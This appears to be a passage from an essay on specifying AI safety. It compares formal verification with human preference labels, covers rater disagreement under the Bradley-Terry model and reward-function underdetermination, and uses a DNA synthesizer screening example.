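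Incomplete specifications can still provide protection. A proof that a synthesizer never makes a listed pathogen remains valid even if the list is incomplete. Young accepts that verification can reduce the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known, $H(O \mid S)$, but says it can't eliminate $H(O) - I(O;S)$, which is the same quantity. Young's practical advice, that systems should recognize when they are uncertain and act cautiously, doesn't depend on the theorem.

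### What human labels add

People can apply concepts they can't define. A rater can recognize that a reply to a grieving person is cruel without giving a rule for cruelty, and a preference label can record that judgment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would give if successful. It puts a pool of human judges at level 1 and hand-written formal specifications of limited properties at level 3. But a formal rule about passwords can't replace a rater's judgment about whether a reply is cruel, even if the rule ranks higher.

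Labels also reflect raters' disagreements without showing whether they come from conflicting values or indecision. Suppose 100 people compare the two hospital plans once each, and 60 prefer to treat the five patients. This could happen because 60 people firmly believe in minimizing total harm and 40 firmly reject it, or because nobody has a firm view and each person would choose that plan 60% of the time. The labels would be the same in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would fit the same difference in scores, about 0.41. Asking each person several similar questions and recording who gave which answer would help distinguish conflicting values from indecision.

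Raters may also have no basis for judging unfamiliar cases. A biologist comparing two unknown sequences may guess, and the resulting label looks as definite as any other. A reward model then has to extend such judgments to cases that nobody labeled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, can't uniquely identify a person's underlying reward function. For example, if raters have judged only advice to adults, one reward model might score the same advice to children just as highly and another might penalize it. Both would fit every label, and more labels about adults would not show which was right.

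Labels and formal specifications can work together. At level 4 of the same scale, a specification is written in logic but uses a trained network to decide whether a concept such as "harmful" applies. A verifier could prove that a synthesizer never makes a sequence that the network flags. As with the pedestrian detector, however, the synthesizer could meet the specification and still make any harmful sequence that the network fails to flag.

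A synthesizer could also refuse everything on the forbidden list, make everything on the approved list and send the remaining orders to experts. If the lists covered 9,500 of 10,000 orders, experts would review only 500. They should be able to answer "I don't know", which an ordinary preference label can't record. A chatbot developer might discard such an answer and ask another rater, but the synthesizer should refuse the order until someone resolves the doubt.
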